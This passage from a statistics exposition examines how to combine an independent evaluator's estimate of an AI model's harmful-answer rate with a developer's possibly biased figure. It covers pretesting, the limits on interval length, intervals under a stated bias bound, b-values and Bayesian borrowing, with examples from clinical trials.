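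Liu and Zhang extend Freeman's result to unequal groups and non-normal outcomes. Using values from a published survey experiment with 453 respondents, they calculate coverage of 92.4% when the carryover difference is zero and as low as 43.3% when it is 0.19 points on a three-point scale. In a second calculation, they fix the difference at a value from another study and increase the sample size. Coverage falls to about 37%, then recovers only because the test eventually rejects nearly every time. At that study's average sample size of 2,879, the procedure discards the second period in more than 99% of simulations.

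If people's responses in the two periods are positively correlated and the carryover difference is no larger than the treatment effect, the carryover test has less power than the test for a treatment effect, which is the one researchers care about. A study large enough to make the carryover test trustworthy could therefore have detected the treatment effect from the first period alone. Similarly, an evaluator who needs thousands of runs to check a developer's figure could probably get a good enough estimate from those runs alone.

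Kabaila and Tissera (2011), in *Effect of a preliminary test of homogeneity of stratum-specific odds ratios*, examined a procedure from medical statistics textbooks. Their example uses the sample sizes of a study of coffee and heart attacks in men under 55, with 1,559 men in one group and 937 in the other. The analyst tests whether the association is equally strong in both groups, then reports one common interval if the test does not reject equality and two separate intervals if it does. The lowest probability that the intervals are right for both groups is about 13%, compared with 95% without the preliminary test. The 13% is not directly comparable with the 19% in the invented example, because here the intervals have to be right about two quantities at once. Kabaila and Tissera also find that the loss of coverage persists as the samples grow and is not confined to extreme parameter values.

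In all of these cases, one of the two options may be biased, but selection can distort the interval even when neither is. *A randomization-based theory for preliminary testing of covariate balance in controlled trials* (Zhao and Ding, 2023) examines randomised trials, where the treatment and control groups may differ by chance in age or health. Some analysts adjust for such differences only if a test finds them. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates both centre on the true effect in large samples, but the final estimate is not normally distributed. Its usual interval can be too narrow with one common method of adjustment and too wide with another. The very low coverage in the other examples, however, comes mainly from undetected bias.

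### Testing on one half of the data

In many statistical problems, splitting the data makes selection harmless. The analyst uses one half to choose a method and the other half to apply it, so the choice cannot depend on chance features of the data used for the final interval. In the example, the analyst would test with 200 of the evaluator's runs and 2,000 of the developer's, then estimate with the other 200 and 2,000.

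Because the halves are independent, coverage is now simply

P′ × (coverage of the average's interval) + (1 − P′) × 95%,

where P′ is the chance that the half-sample test passes.

| Reporting bias | Coverage, all data used for both steps | Coverage, separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 1 point | 42% | 67% |
| 2 points | 23% | 24% |
| 3 points | 46% | 26% |
| 5 points | 87% | 59% |
| 8 points | 95% | 90% |
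| Lowest at any bias | 19% | 21% |

Splitting the data restores 95% coverage if there is no bias, but it hardly changes the lowest coverage and makes coverage worse for biases of 3 points or more. This is because passing the test does not remove the bias. The developer's procedure has the same Δ in both halves, so the pooled average is biased however the analyst decided to pool. The half-sample test also misses bias more often, with a 2-point bias passing 85% of the time, compared with 75% when the test uses all the data.

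Liu and Zhang distinguish two sources of low coverage, a bias that the test fails to detect and the selection itself. Splitting the data removes only the second. After a pass, selection causes no problem even without splitting, because the average and T are independent even when both use all the data. Splitting therefore helps only after a rejection, where it widens the interval from ±2.9 points to ±4.2.

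Testing on older data has the same weakness. If an evaluator found close agreement on last year's model and now pools without a new test, the pooled estimate avoids selection on the new data but still includes any bias in the developer's procedure this year.

### Choosing the rule or the benchmarks afterwards

All these calculations assume that the analyst chose the test, the critical value and the estimator before seeing the results. If the analyst chose them afterwards, the true coverage is usually impossible to calculate.

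In the example, critical values of 1.96 and 1 are both defensible, but they lead to estimates on opposite sides of the release limit. The absolute value of T falls between them in 27% of studies with no bias and 31% with a 1-point bias, so an analyst who chooses c after seeing the data can often choose the estimate too. Suppose the analyst skips the test, calculates both intervals and reports whichever lies below 9%. If the true rate is exactly 9% and there is no bias, this raises the chance of a wrong release from 2.5% to nearly 5%.

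Deciding by eye that 8% and 10% are close enough to average is also a pretest, but one with no stated critical value.

Searching many benchmarks for agreement is worse. Suppose that a developer and an evaluator both report results on ten independent benchmarks with the standard errors of the example, and that the developer's figure has the break-even bias of 1.56 points on every one. In 94% of such studies, at least one benchmark will show a gap of less than 0.8 points. If an analyst pools only on that benchmark, which will seem the most trustworthy, the interval will contain the true rate 6% of the time, the same as on a benchmark picked at random, because the pooled average is independent of the gap.

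Errors accumulate across benchmarks even when the analyst reports all ten and follows one rule throughout. With no bias on any benchmark, at least one of the ten naive intervals misses its true rate in 59% of studies, compared with 40% for intervals that use only the independent samples. If the bias is 1 point on each benchmark, at least one naive interval is practically certain to miss.

Some procedures make these choices automatically, as Gao and Yang's does for the critical value and the borrowing weight. An analyst can commit to such a procedure in advance and study its coverage by simulation, which is impossible for a choice made by eye. The choice still depends on the data, however, so the final interval has to allow for it. Agreeing on a critical value beforehand is not enough either, since the coverage figures in the first table already assume this.

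## How much any valid interval can gain

An analyst can widen the interval after a pretest until it is valid at every reporting bias, but this gives up most or all of the precision that the developer's result seemed to add. If the bias may take any value, no valid 95% interval can be more than 15% shorter on average than the independent-only one, no matter how the analyst uses the developer's result or how many runs the developer did.

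### Two explanations for one figure

A developer's figure of 8% is equally consistent with a true rate of 8% and no bias, or a true rate of 10% and a bias of −2 points. The developer's results follow the same distribution in both cases, centred on 8%, so more developer runs would measure the 8% more precisely but would not help distinguish the two cases. Only the independent sample can do that, because its estimate centres on 8% in the first case and 10% in the second. These centres differ by only 1.33 of the evaluator's standard errors.

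If the true rate is 10%, a valid interval must contain 10% in at least 95% of studies. Rejecting 10% when the interval excludes it is therefore a test with an error rate of at most 5%. The most powerful such test of the second case against the first ignores the developer's result and rejects 10% if the evaluator's estimate is below 10 − 1.645 × 1.5 = 7.5%. If the true rate is 8%, the estimate is below this threshold in only 38% of studies.

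When the true rate is 8% and the developer is unbiased, any valid interval must therefore still contain 10% in at least 62% of studies and 8% in at least 95%. So in at least 57% of studies it contains both rates and is at least 2 points wide. The ordinary interval around the weighted average is only 1.6 points wide.

### The minimum length

The same argument applies to every rival rate. The table shows the share of studies in which each interval contains a rival rate, when the true rate is 8% and the developer is unbiased. Rival rates equally far below 8% give the same percentages.

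| Rival rate | Bias that would explain the developer's 8% | Minimum for any valid interval | Independent-only interval | Weighted average's interval (not valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −1 point | 84% | 90% | 32% |
| 10% | −2 points | 62% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 11% | −3 points | 36% | 48% | 0% |
| 12% | −4 points | 15% | 24% | 0% |
| 13% | −5 points | 5% | 8% | 0% |

These percentages determine the average length. An interval's length is the total of all the rates it contains, so its average length is the chance that it contains each rate, added up over all rates. Pratt used this fact in 1961 to show that the most powerful tests give the shortest average interval. For a rival x standard errors from the true rate, the smallest possible chance is Φ(1.645 − x), so

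minimum average length = 2σ_A ∫₀^∞ Φ(1.645 − x) dx = 2σ_A [1.645 × 0.95 + φ(1.645)] = 3.33σ_A.

The ordinary interval is 2 × 1.96σ_A = 3.92σ_A long, so the largest possible reduction in length is 15%. In the example, the ordinary interval is 5.9 points long and the minimum is 5.0 points. The limit is the same if the developer's procedure is biased, because for any true rate and bias, other combinations of the two give the developer's results the same distribution.

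Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, compare the best fixed-length interval with the shortest possible average length in a broad class of regression problems. When errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, as they do here, the shortest possible average length is 84.99% of the best fixed length. They note that Pratt's example gives the same figure.

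An evaluator would need 1/0.85² = 1.38 times as many runs, or about 550 instead of 400, to shorten the independent-only interval by 15%. For an analyst who assumes nothing about the bias, the developer's 4,000 runs therefore help at most as much as about 150 more independent runs would, and this limit would be the same with four million developer runs.

### An interval that comes close to the limit

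The tests behind this minimum are one-sided, and a guess at the true rate determines the side. They reject a rate above the guess only if the independent estimate is too low, and a rate below it only if the estimate is too high. To get the resulting interval, the analyst takes the 90% independent interval, a ± 1.645σ_A, and extends it to include the guess if necessary. This interval can miss the true rate on only one side, so it has at least 95% coverage however poor the guess is.

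The developer's figure can serve as the guess because it is independent of the evaluator's sample. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 7.5% to 12.5% and already contains 8%. With no bias, the average width is 5.01 points, almost exactly the minimum. With a bias of 2 points, the interval is on average 9% narrower than the ordinary one. The two are equally wide at a bias of about 3 points, and at 4 points the interval is 12% wider. Armstrong and Kolesár think that aiming for the shortest interval at a single guess is seldom desirable in practice, and they use the result mainly as a benchmark for other methods.

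The shorter interval can also double the risk of a wrong release. The ordinary interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas this one can put the whole 5% on one side. If the true rate is exactly 9% and the developer's figure is well below that, the shorter interval lies wholly below 9% in 5% of studies instead of 2.5%.

### No gain in power

The developer's result cannot improve the release decision alone if the limit on wrong releases must hold at every bias. For any passing rate and bias, there is another bias that gives the same distribution of developer results when the true rate is exactly 9%. The best test therefore uses only the independent sample. With a 2.5% limit on wrong releases and a true rate of 8%, that test leads to release in about 10% of studies.

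Using the weighted average instead would raise this chance to 68% if the developer's procedure is unbiased. But if the true rate is 9% and the procedure understates it by 1 point, the same rule would lead to wrongly releasing the model in 61% of studies.

Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove a similar result for trials that borrow data from earlier ones. The earlier results are fixed numbers by the time the new trial starts, so the outcome of any borrowing rule depends only on the new data, even if the rule borrows less when the earlier and new results conflict. For many one-sided questions, one test of the new data has the highest power against every alternative at a given error rate, so no borrowing rule with the same error rate has higher power.

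The example is a trial of a drug in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% would be uninteresting. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The last two columns give the chance of declaring the drug effective if the children's true response rate is 20% or 30%.

| Method | Responders needed among the children | True rate 20% (error) | True rate 30% (power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's data only | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
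| Adult data at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Test-and-pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Test-and-pool has 69% power rather than 42%, but its error rate is 16%, and a test that used only the children's data and required 11 responders would have the same power and error rate. When Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues tightened the significance level used after the pretest to 2%, the error rate returned to 4.3%, but the requirement rose to 13 responders, so the gain in power disappeared.

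A badly designed borrowing rule can even reduce power. In another of their examples, the analyst borrows only if the children's response rate exactly equals the adults' rate of 30 in 100. After the test is corrected to control its error rate, the drug passes if 12 children respond, fails if 13, 14 or 15 respond, and passes if 16 or more respond.

Two-sided tests are a partial exception. Borrowing either raises their error rate or makes them less likely to reject some false values than the true one. The 15% reduction in interval length depends on tests with the second problem.

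Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues argue that strict error control is the wrong requirement for borrowing when the external data are trustworthy, and report that the US Food and Drug Administration discusses borrowing designs case by case. In *Bayesian methods*, researchers planning the sepsis trial TIGRIS use an earlier trial to gain power and openly accept a chance above 5% of finding a benefit when there is none. They add that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain. An evaluator could accept the same trade-off for a release decision, but would then need a reason to trust the developer's procedure.

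### Estimates can adapt to the bias

The limits on point estimates are less severe. Still, no combination can beat the independent sample at every bias. Oberst and colleagues explain why by replacing the biased source with an arbitrary constant. If nothing limits the bias, a developer's figure of 8% may be no more informative than one picked at random. Stein showed that no estimator of a single mean has a lower mean squared error than the sample average at every true value, so a method that gains at small biases must lose at others.

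With three or more rates, an analyst can reduce the total squared error across all of them, whatever their true values. But this does not guarantee an improvement for any particular rate, so it would not help with a release decision that depends on a single rate.

The possible loss is limited, however. Oberst and colleagues prove that if the two sources are independent and their variances are known, the combined estimate with a weight based on the observed gap has at most 2.25 times the mean squared error of the independent sample alone, so its typical error is at most 1.5 times as large.

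Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, compare estimators with an "oracle", an imaginary analyst who knows a limit on the bias. If the limit is at least σ_A, the oracle uses the unbiased source alone. Otherwise, it uses the precision-weighted average. Its mean squared error is at most

σ_A²/(1 + r) + the smaller of σ_A² and the squared limit,

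and no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

A real analyst doesn't know the limit, so Chen and colleagues propose an "anchored thresholding" estimator, which is soft thresholding with a threshold λ that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the smaller sample size. With their usual setting and 400 independent runs, λ is 1.22 and the estimate in the invented example is 8.2%. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimator's mean squared error is within a logarithmic factor of the oracle's.

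Simulations tested this with a randomised trial of about 250 people and observational data on 10,000. An unrecorded variable biased the observational data, and its strength varied across simulations. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the oracle's.

| Strength of the unrecorded variable | Trial alone | Observational data alone | Anchored thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
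| 0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 2.3 |

In the paper's other versions of this simulation, anchored thresholding at the same setting had 1.2 to 4.5 times the oracle's error. It is never the best method in the table, but it avoids the very large errors of the other two. It still has more than twice the trial's error when the bias is huge and obvious, because soft thresholding never completely discards the biased source.

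### Why intervals cannot adapt

Chen and colleagues prove that interval length does not adapt in the same way. If an interval must be valid for every bias up to some limit, its average length depends on that limit, even when the actual bias is much smaller. Unless the bias is known in advance to be well below σ_A, no valid interval can improve on the independent-only one by more than a constant factor. Pratt's argument shows how small that factor is when the bias is unlimited.

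The difference arises because an estimate can be accurate without the analyst knowing that it is. Soft thresholding, for example, has a small typical error if there is no bias and a larger one if the bias is large. An analyst can accept that tradeoff and use the method. But to report a margin based on the smaller error, the analyst would have to know that the bias is small, and cannot establish that from the data.

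Chen and colleagues also applied their estimator to ten cardiovascular drug trials that other researchers had imitated with insurance records. In the LEADER trial, a diabetes drug lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 1.83 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.72. The insurance records gave a reduction of 0.71 points, with a standard error of 0.07, and the combined estimate was a reduction of 0.75 points. In another trial, CARMELINA, the combined estimate had the opposite sign from the trial's own estimate.

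All ten combined estimates lay within the trials' 95% intervals, but Chen and colleagues' table doesn't give the estimates' standard errors. For the LEADER trial, any interval that is valid however biased the insurance records are must be at least 2.4 points wide on average. The ordinary interval from those records alone is about 0.3 points wide.

### Assumptions that would allow a shorter interval

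The limit depends on what the analyst assumes about the bias. Armstrong and Kolesár show that little improvement is possible when the assumptions are symmetric (if a bias of +2 is possible, so is −2) and convex (any value between two possible biases is also possible). In their study of 6,558 elections to the US House of Representatives, the largest possible gain was under 5%. The data could show that an assumed limit on the curvature of the relationship was too low, but could not justify a tighter interval.

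*Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) extends the conclusion to economic models in which some of the estimating equations may be wrong. The paper's interval allows for a stated amount of error in these equations, and using the data to judge which equations are wrong, or by how much, cannot substantially improve on that interval. The same limit applies to Gao and Yang's method of using the data to choose a critical value and borrowing weight.

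If the direction of the bias were known, one end of the developer's own interval would be a valid limit. If the developer's procedure could only overstate the harmful-answer rate, the interval's upper end, 8.8%, would be a valid upper limit, and the model would pass the 9% rule. But developers have an interest in low figures, so an outside evaluator has little reason to assume this. It is more plausible that developers can only understate the rate, which would make 7.2% a valid lower limit. A lower limit can show that a model fails the rule, but not that it passes.

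An analyst could also accept a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage on average over a range of biases, but coverage at the actual bias could then be poor. The remaining option is to assume a limit on the size of the bias. By Chen and colleagues' result, this can shorten the interval greatly only if the limit is well below σ_A (1.5 points in the example).

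## Intervals under a stated bound on the developer's bias

An analyst who assumes that the reporting bias is at most B points in either direction can report a shorter interval that is still valid under that assumption. The estimate stays at the weighted average, 8.15%, and the interval around it is just wide enough to allow for a bias of up to B. In the example, the half-width is 1.1 points for B = 0.5 and 1.6 points for B = 1. When B is about 2.4, the interval is as wide as the independent-only interval (±2.9 points), so using the developer's result this way no longer helps.

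### Widening the interval for the worst allowed bias

The average passes on the fraction w = 0.92 of the developer's bias. Its error therefore follows a normal curve with a standard deviation s of 0.41 points and a mean of at most wB in either direction. If an interval has a fixed width, its coverage falls steadily as the bias grows, as a lemma in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) shows. An interval with 95% coverage at a bias of exactly B thus has at least 95% coverage at every smaller bias. The half-width it needs is

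half-width = s × c(wB/s), where c(u) solves Φ(c − u) − Φ(−c − u) = 0.95.

The number c(u) is the 95% quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean u and standard deviation 1 (a folded normal distribution). *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) derives this formula and notes that Armstrong and Kolesár also give it. With no bias, c is the usual 1.96. Once u exceeds about 1, c is almost exactly u + 1.645, so the half-width in the example is roughly 0.92B + 0.68 points.

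The multiplier drops from 1.96 to 1.645 because the bias cannot be at both ends of its range at once. If the developer understates the rate by B, nearly all the misses are on one side, so the whole 5% error allowance can go to that side. Lin and colleagues show that computing an ordinary interval for every possible bias and reporting the union gives a wider interval than necessary. At B = 1, the union has a half-width of 1.73 points instead of 1.60. They also consider subtracting an estimate of the bias from the average, but if that estimate is the observed gap, the result is just the evaluator's 10%.

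When the interval's misses all fall on one side, the risk of a wrong release can rise from 2.5% to 5%, as it can with the interval built around a guess. An analyst who must keep that risk at 2.5% needs an upper limit of 8.15 + wB + 1.96s.

### Choosing the weights for the bound

The precision weights are best only if the bias is zero. If the bias is bounded by B, the analyst can choose the weight on the developer's result that gives the shortest interval. A smaller weight reduces the bias but adds noise from the evaluator's sample. The best weight depends only on B and the two standard errors, so the analyst can choose it without looking at the results.

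| Bound B | Half-width, precision weights | Best weight on the developer's result | Half-width, best weight | Estimate, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 points | 1.14 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 8.3% |
| 1 point | 1.60 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 8.4% |
| 2 points | 2.53 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 8.8% |
| 3 points | 3.45 | 0.22 | 2.62 | 9.6% |
| 4 points | 4.38 | 0.13 | 2.75 | 9.7% |

The gain is small for tight bounds and large for loose ones. With the best weight, the interval is never wider than the independent-only interval. At B = 1 it is as narrow as an interval from about 1,440 independent runs, so assuming the bound helps the evaluator as much as about 1,000 extra runs would. More developer runs would narrow the interval further, but even an unlimited number would leave a half-width of 1 point at B = 1, because the developer's bias could still be that large.

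These gains depend entirely on the bound being correct. If an analyst assumes B = 1 but the bias is 2 points, the interval with precision weights contains the true rate in only 28% of studies, and the interval with the best weight in 43%. Armstrong and colleagues similarly note that the mean squared error of estimates tuned to a stated bound grows rapidly and without limit once the bias exceeds that bound.

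### The b-value

Lin and colleagues compute an interval for each of a range of bounds, so they don't have to commit to one. They then plot the intervals against the bound to find where the conclusion changes. They express the bound B in units of the unbiased estimate's standard error σ_A, as b = B/σ_A. The b-value is the smallest b at which the interval includes the value under test.

The example tests whether the harmful-answer rate is below 9%. The weighted average is 0.85 percentage points below that threshold, or 2.06 of its standard errors. Setting c(wB/s) equal to 2.06 gives wB/s = 0.32, so B is 0.14 points and the b-value is 0.1. The conclusion that the model meets the rule holds only if the developer's bias is smaller than 0.14 points. Seven timed-out runs that the developer left out of its 4,000 would be enough to overturn this conclusion if all seven would have ended in harmful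 answers. With an upper confidence limit that keeps the risk of a wrong release at 2.5%, the largest tolerable bias is 0.04 points.

The evaluator's sample may also be biased. In *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, Zou and Ding (2026) extend the method to any number of studies that may all be biased, and call the corresponding threshold the maximum bias for significance. If both parties' figures in the example could be biased by the same amount, the conclusion would still hold with a bias of up to 0.13 points in each.

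A larger b-value means a more robust conclusion. Lin and colleagues give the example of an unbiased estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1, which cannot exclude zero on its own, and a biased estimate of 2 with one-tenth the variance. Their formula for the weighted average gives a b-value of about 1.6, so the conclusion that the true value is above zero would still hold if the bias were one and a half standard errors of the unbiased estimate.

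In the real-data example, the study of schooling and earnings, the less biased estimate uses quarter of birth and is precise enough in the full sample to show that schooling raises earnings. The sample of black men is much smaller, and the interval from that estimate alone includes zero. Combining it with the more precise but possibly biased regression estimate gives an interval that excludes zero, provided the assumed bias is small. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the bias is that small, based on what else affects both schooling and earnings.

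The approach also covers several biased sources at once, each with its own bound. The b-value is then a boundary instead of a single number. With two developers' reports on the same model, for example, it would be a curve showing the largest bias in one report at which the conclusion still holds, for each amount of bias in the other.

### Intervals for the pretest and soft thresholding

Lin and colleagues construct the same kind of interval around the pretest and soft-thresholding estimates. Neither estimate has a normally distributed error, so the half-width has no simple formula and has to be found by numerical search.

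The search is harder for the pretest because its coverage falls and then rises as the bias grows, so the analyst must check every bias from zero to B to find the worst case. Lin and colleagues prove that with soft thresholding, coverage only falls as the bias grows. The analyst then needs to check only a bias of B, as with the weighted average. The table gives half-widths in points for the running example, with both thresholds at 1.96, Lin and colleagues' default.

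| Bound B | Weighted average | Pretest | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 points | 1.14 | 2.47 | 1.16 |
| 1 point | 1.60 | 2.51 | 1.60 |
| 2 points | 2.53 | 2.71 | 2.48 |
| 3 points | 3.45 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| 4 points | 4.38 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
| No limit | no limit | 4.74 | 5.29 |

The pretest interval is wide even for small bounds because it must allow for the studies in which the test rejects by chance. Soft thresholding gives a much narrower interval when the bound is small. Lin and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and because its interval stays bounded however large the bias is.

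The second advantage is worth little in practice. When the bias is very large, soft thresholding shifts the evaluator's estimate by its maximum pull, here 2.83 points, and the interval has to allow for that shift:

half-width = σ_A × c(2.83/σ_A) = 1.5 × 3.53 = 5.3 points.

This is 80% wider than the independent-only interval, which is also valid at every bias and needs no developer data. Lin and colleagues' illustration has the same problem, with a limit of about ±3.5 standard errors of the unbiased estimate, compared with ±1.96 for that estimate alone. A lower threshold reduces the excess width but cannot eliminate it. The limit is ±4.0 points with λ = 1.07, the value from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, and ±3.6 points with λ = 0.74. In the example, soft thresholding at 1.96 gives a wider interval than the independent sample alone once B exceeds about 2.5 points.

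The recommended method can also miss harm that the independent sample alone would reveal. Suppose the evaluator had found 50 harmful answers in 400 instead of 40. The independent-only interval would run from 9.3% to 15.7%, which would show that the model fails the 9% rule. The soft-thresholding estimate would be 9.4%, and its interval would include 9% at every bound on the developer's bias, including zero.

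In the original example, the soft-thresholding estimate equals the weighted average, but its interval at B = 0 is slightly wider and ends at 9.01%. Its b-value is therefore 0, as is the pretest's, while the weighted average has a b-value of 0.1. Lin and colleagues propose preferring procedures with larger b-values, but here that would favour the weighted average, which they advise against. An analyst who computed all three b-values and reported the largest would be selecting a method after seeing the data.

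If the analyst has settled on a bound, the weighted average with the best weight gives a shorter interval than soft thresholding at every positive bound in the table. Soft thresholding is more useful when the analyst wants one estimate for readers who disagree about the bias, because its estimate does not change with the bound.

### Where the bound can come from

The data can show that a proposed bound B is too small, but not that it is large enough. If B is 1 point, the two results should differ by less than 3.6 points in at least 95% of studies, so a larger gap would be evidence against the bound. It is safe to raise B in response, since this only widens the interval, but not to lower B because the results happen to be close.

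Zou and Ding point out that disagreement between sources gives only a lower limit on the bias. They reanalysed 15 trials of antidepressants with a combined improvement of 13.1 points on a depression scale. The trials' results differ so much that the bound must be at least 2.1 points, but the finding that patients improved would hold even if every trial were biased by up to 12.8 points. Only outside knowledge can show whether biases that large are plausible.

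The parties need to write B down before either of them sees the results. If they instead set B equal to the observed gap, 2 points in the example, the interval's coverage is 87% when the bias is 1 point, 70% when it is 2 points and about 67% when it is very large. Coverage falls because the gap is sometimes small by chance even when the bias is large, and the interval is then too narrow. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) states the general rule that, for intervals of this kind, choosing the weights from the study design preserves the coverage guarantee but estimating the bound from the same outcomes does not.

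The bound could be based on the biases found in previous, related studies, as Zou and Ding suggest. For AI developers, that record is short and noisy. Epoch AI's eight comparisons could not reliably detect biases of 1 point. Even if an evaluator knew eight past biases exactly, and the next developer were no different from the others, its bias would have a one in nine chance of exceeding the largest of the eight. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 past cases, all involving similar tests.

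Documented settings can bound the bias from particular causes. Suppose the developer discloses that 20 further runs timed out, and a check of its grader shows that it misses at most 5% of harmful answers. In the worst case, the true number of harmful answers is 320/0.95 + 20, or about 357 in 4,020 runs (8.9%), so these two causes could make the reported rate at most 0.9 percentage points too low. With B = 0.9, the interval runs from 6.6% to 9.7%. This bound covers only those two causes, so the evaluator would still have to confirm that the checkpoint, prompts and number of attempts match the target.

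A regulator could also set one bound for all developers. If B were fixed at 1 point, a model would pass the 9% rule only if the weighted average were below 7.4%. A fixed bound would prevent arguments over each case and stop anyone from choosing the bound after seeing the results. But it would be set by convention rather than measured, and the interval would be invalid for any developer whose bias exceeded it. The regulator could reduce that risk by applying a larger bound to developers that don't release the records needed to check the smaller one.

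When a report gives a b-value, readers must still decide whether a bias of 0.14 points is plausible. They can judge this more fairly if they decide how large a bias is plausible before they learn which answer favours release.

### Bias in one direction

An evaluator may be willing to assume that any bias makes the model look safer. Suppose the bias is between −1 point and zero. The evaluator can add half a point to the developer's figure, which leaves a bias of at most half a point in either direction, and then use the bias-aware interval.

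| Assumption about the bias | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point in either direction | 6.5% to 9.8% |
| At most 1 point, and only downwards | 7.5% to 9.8% |

Knowing the direction of the bias raises the lower end of the interval by almost a point but leaves the upper end unchanged, because the developer could still be understating the rate by the full point.

If the size of the bias has no limit, only the lower end of the independent-only interval can improve. Taking the lower end from the weighted average instead raises it from 7.1% to 7.3%.

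The developer's report is more useful when it is unfavourable. If it had given a rate of 12% (480 harmful answers in 4,000 runs), the lower end of its own interval would be 11.0%. The model would then fail the 9% rule even if the developer had understated the rate by an unknown amount. This assumes that the developer did not overstate the rate, which also needs checking because an automatic grader, for instance, might flag many harmless answers.

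### A prior distribution for the bias

A Bayesian analyst describes the bias with a probability distribution instead of a hard limit. Suppose the bias follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the prior spread. From the analyst's point of view, the developer's figure then has variance σ_D² + 1² = 1.18 instead of 0.18. The precision weights become

developer's weight = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_D² + 1²) = 2.25/3.43 = 0.66.

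The estimate is 8.7%, with a 95% interval of 7.0% to 10.4%. If the analyst expected the developer to understate the rate by 1 point on average, with the same spread, the estimate would be 9.3%.

This interval has 95% coverage on average over the prior. If an evaluator applied it to many developers whose biases actually had a standard deviation of 1 point, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Coverage at a particular bias can be quite different from 95%.

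| Prior spread | Estimate and interval | Coverage, no bias | Coverage, 1 point | Coverage, 2 points | Coverage, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.3% ± 1.2 | 99% | 79% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 8.7% ± 1.7 | 99.7% | 97% | 76% | 34% |
| 2 points | 9.3% ± 2.4 | 98% | 98% | 95% | 91% |

With a prior spread of 1 point, coverage is above 95% for biases up to about 1.2 points and falls quickly beyond that, so that it averages 95% over the prior. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) similarly defines a Bayesian error rate as an average over a distribution of true values. This equals the ordinary error rate if the distribution is a single point and the analysis uses no prior information.

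Average coverage can sometimes be guaranteed under weaker assumptions. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) builds intervals for many quantities at once. These intervals allow for any distribution with a given mean square, not only a normal one. If we apply that idea here and assume only that the root mean square of the biases across developers is 1 point, average coverage of the ±1.7 interval could be as low as about 92%. In the worst case, most developers have no bias and about one in eight has a bias of 2.9 points.

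An average guarantee is reasonable when nobody chooses the bias. The results of a past clinical trial, for example, do not depend on how a later analyst uses them. A developer, however, has an interest in the outcome, may know the rule in advance, and decides which checkpoint, grader and runs to report. If the true rate is 9% and the developer understates it by 2 points, the Bayesian interval with a 1-point spread lies entirely below 9% in 24% of studies, and high coverage for honest developers does not make up for that. Worst-case coverage up to a stated bound is the better standard for a release decision, while a prior may be adequate for internal monitoring or for deciding what to test next.

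### Power priors and dynamic borrowing

Clinical statisticians have developed many Bayesian methods for borrowing from earlier studies. A common one is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the external data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. *Case Weighted Adaptive Power Priors for Hybrid Control Analyses with Time-to-Event Data* (2023) gives the form

posterior ∝ likelihood of the new data × (likelihood of the external data)^a₀ × initial prior.

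For a rate, each of the developer's runs counts as a₀ of a run. With a₀ = 0.1, the developer's 320 harmful answers in 4,000 runs count as 32 in 400. Adding the evaluator's 40 in 400 gives 72 in 800, or 9.0%, with an interval from 7.0% to 11.0%. A prior standard deviation of 1 percentage point on the bias corresponds to an a₀ of about 0.16, so the developer's 4,000 runs count as about 620.

If the two sources agree perfectly, a discounted interval is wider than necessary. In the same paper's calculation, with 100 patients in each source, a test with a nominal error rate of 2.5% has an actual rate of 1.6% when a₀ is 0.41. When the sources differ, a fixed discount can make the interval too narrow.

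Dynamic borrowing reduces the weight on the developer's results when they conflict with the independent sample. *From priors to performance* (2026) cites several versions, including normalized power priors, elastic priors and self-adapting mixture priors. Suppose an analyst uses a mixture prior that gives equal probability to no bias and to a bias with a spread of 5 points. The observed gap of 2 points raises the probability of no bias to 61% and gives an estimate of 8.8%. If the gap had been 5 points with the same standard errors, that probability would be 3% and the analyst would almost ignore the developer's results. Dynamic borrowing is a smoother version of the pretest, and it also often misses a bias of 1 or 2 points.

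*A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) shows how much dynamic weights help. The design borrows past control patients with a response rate of 30%, and its chance of wrongly declaring a treatment effective is about 10% if new control patients respond at the same rate. If their true rate is 35%, that chance rises to 17–24% with a fixed prior, depending on how much the design borrows, and to 13–18% with dynamic power priors. The spread of the prior also matters. In *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026), a prior that allows no difference between past and current patients severely inflates the error rate, while one that allows a modest difference keeps it close to the nominal level and still gains power.

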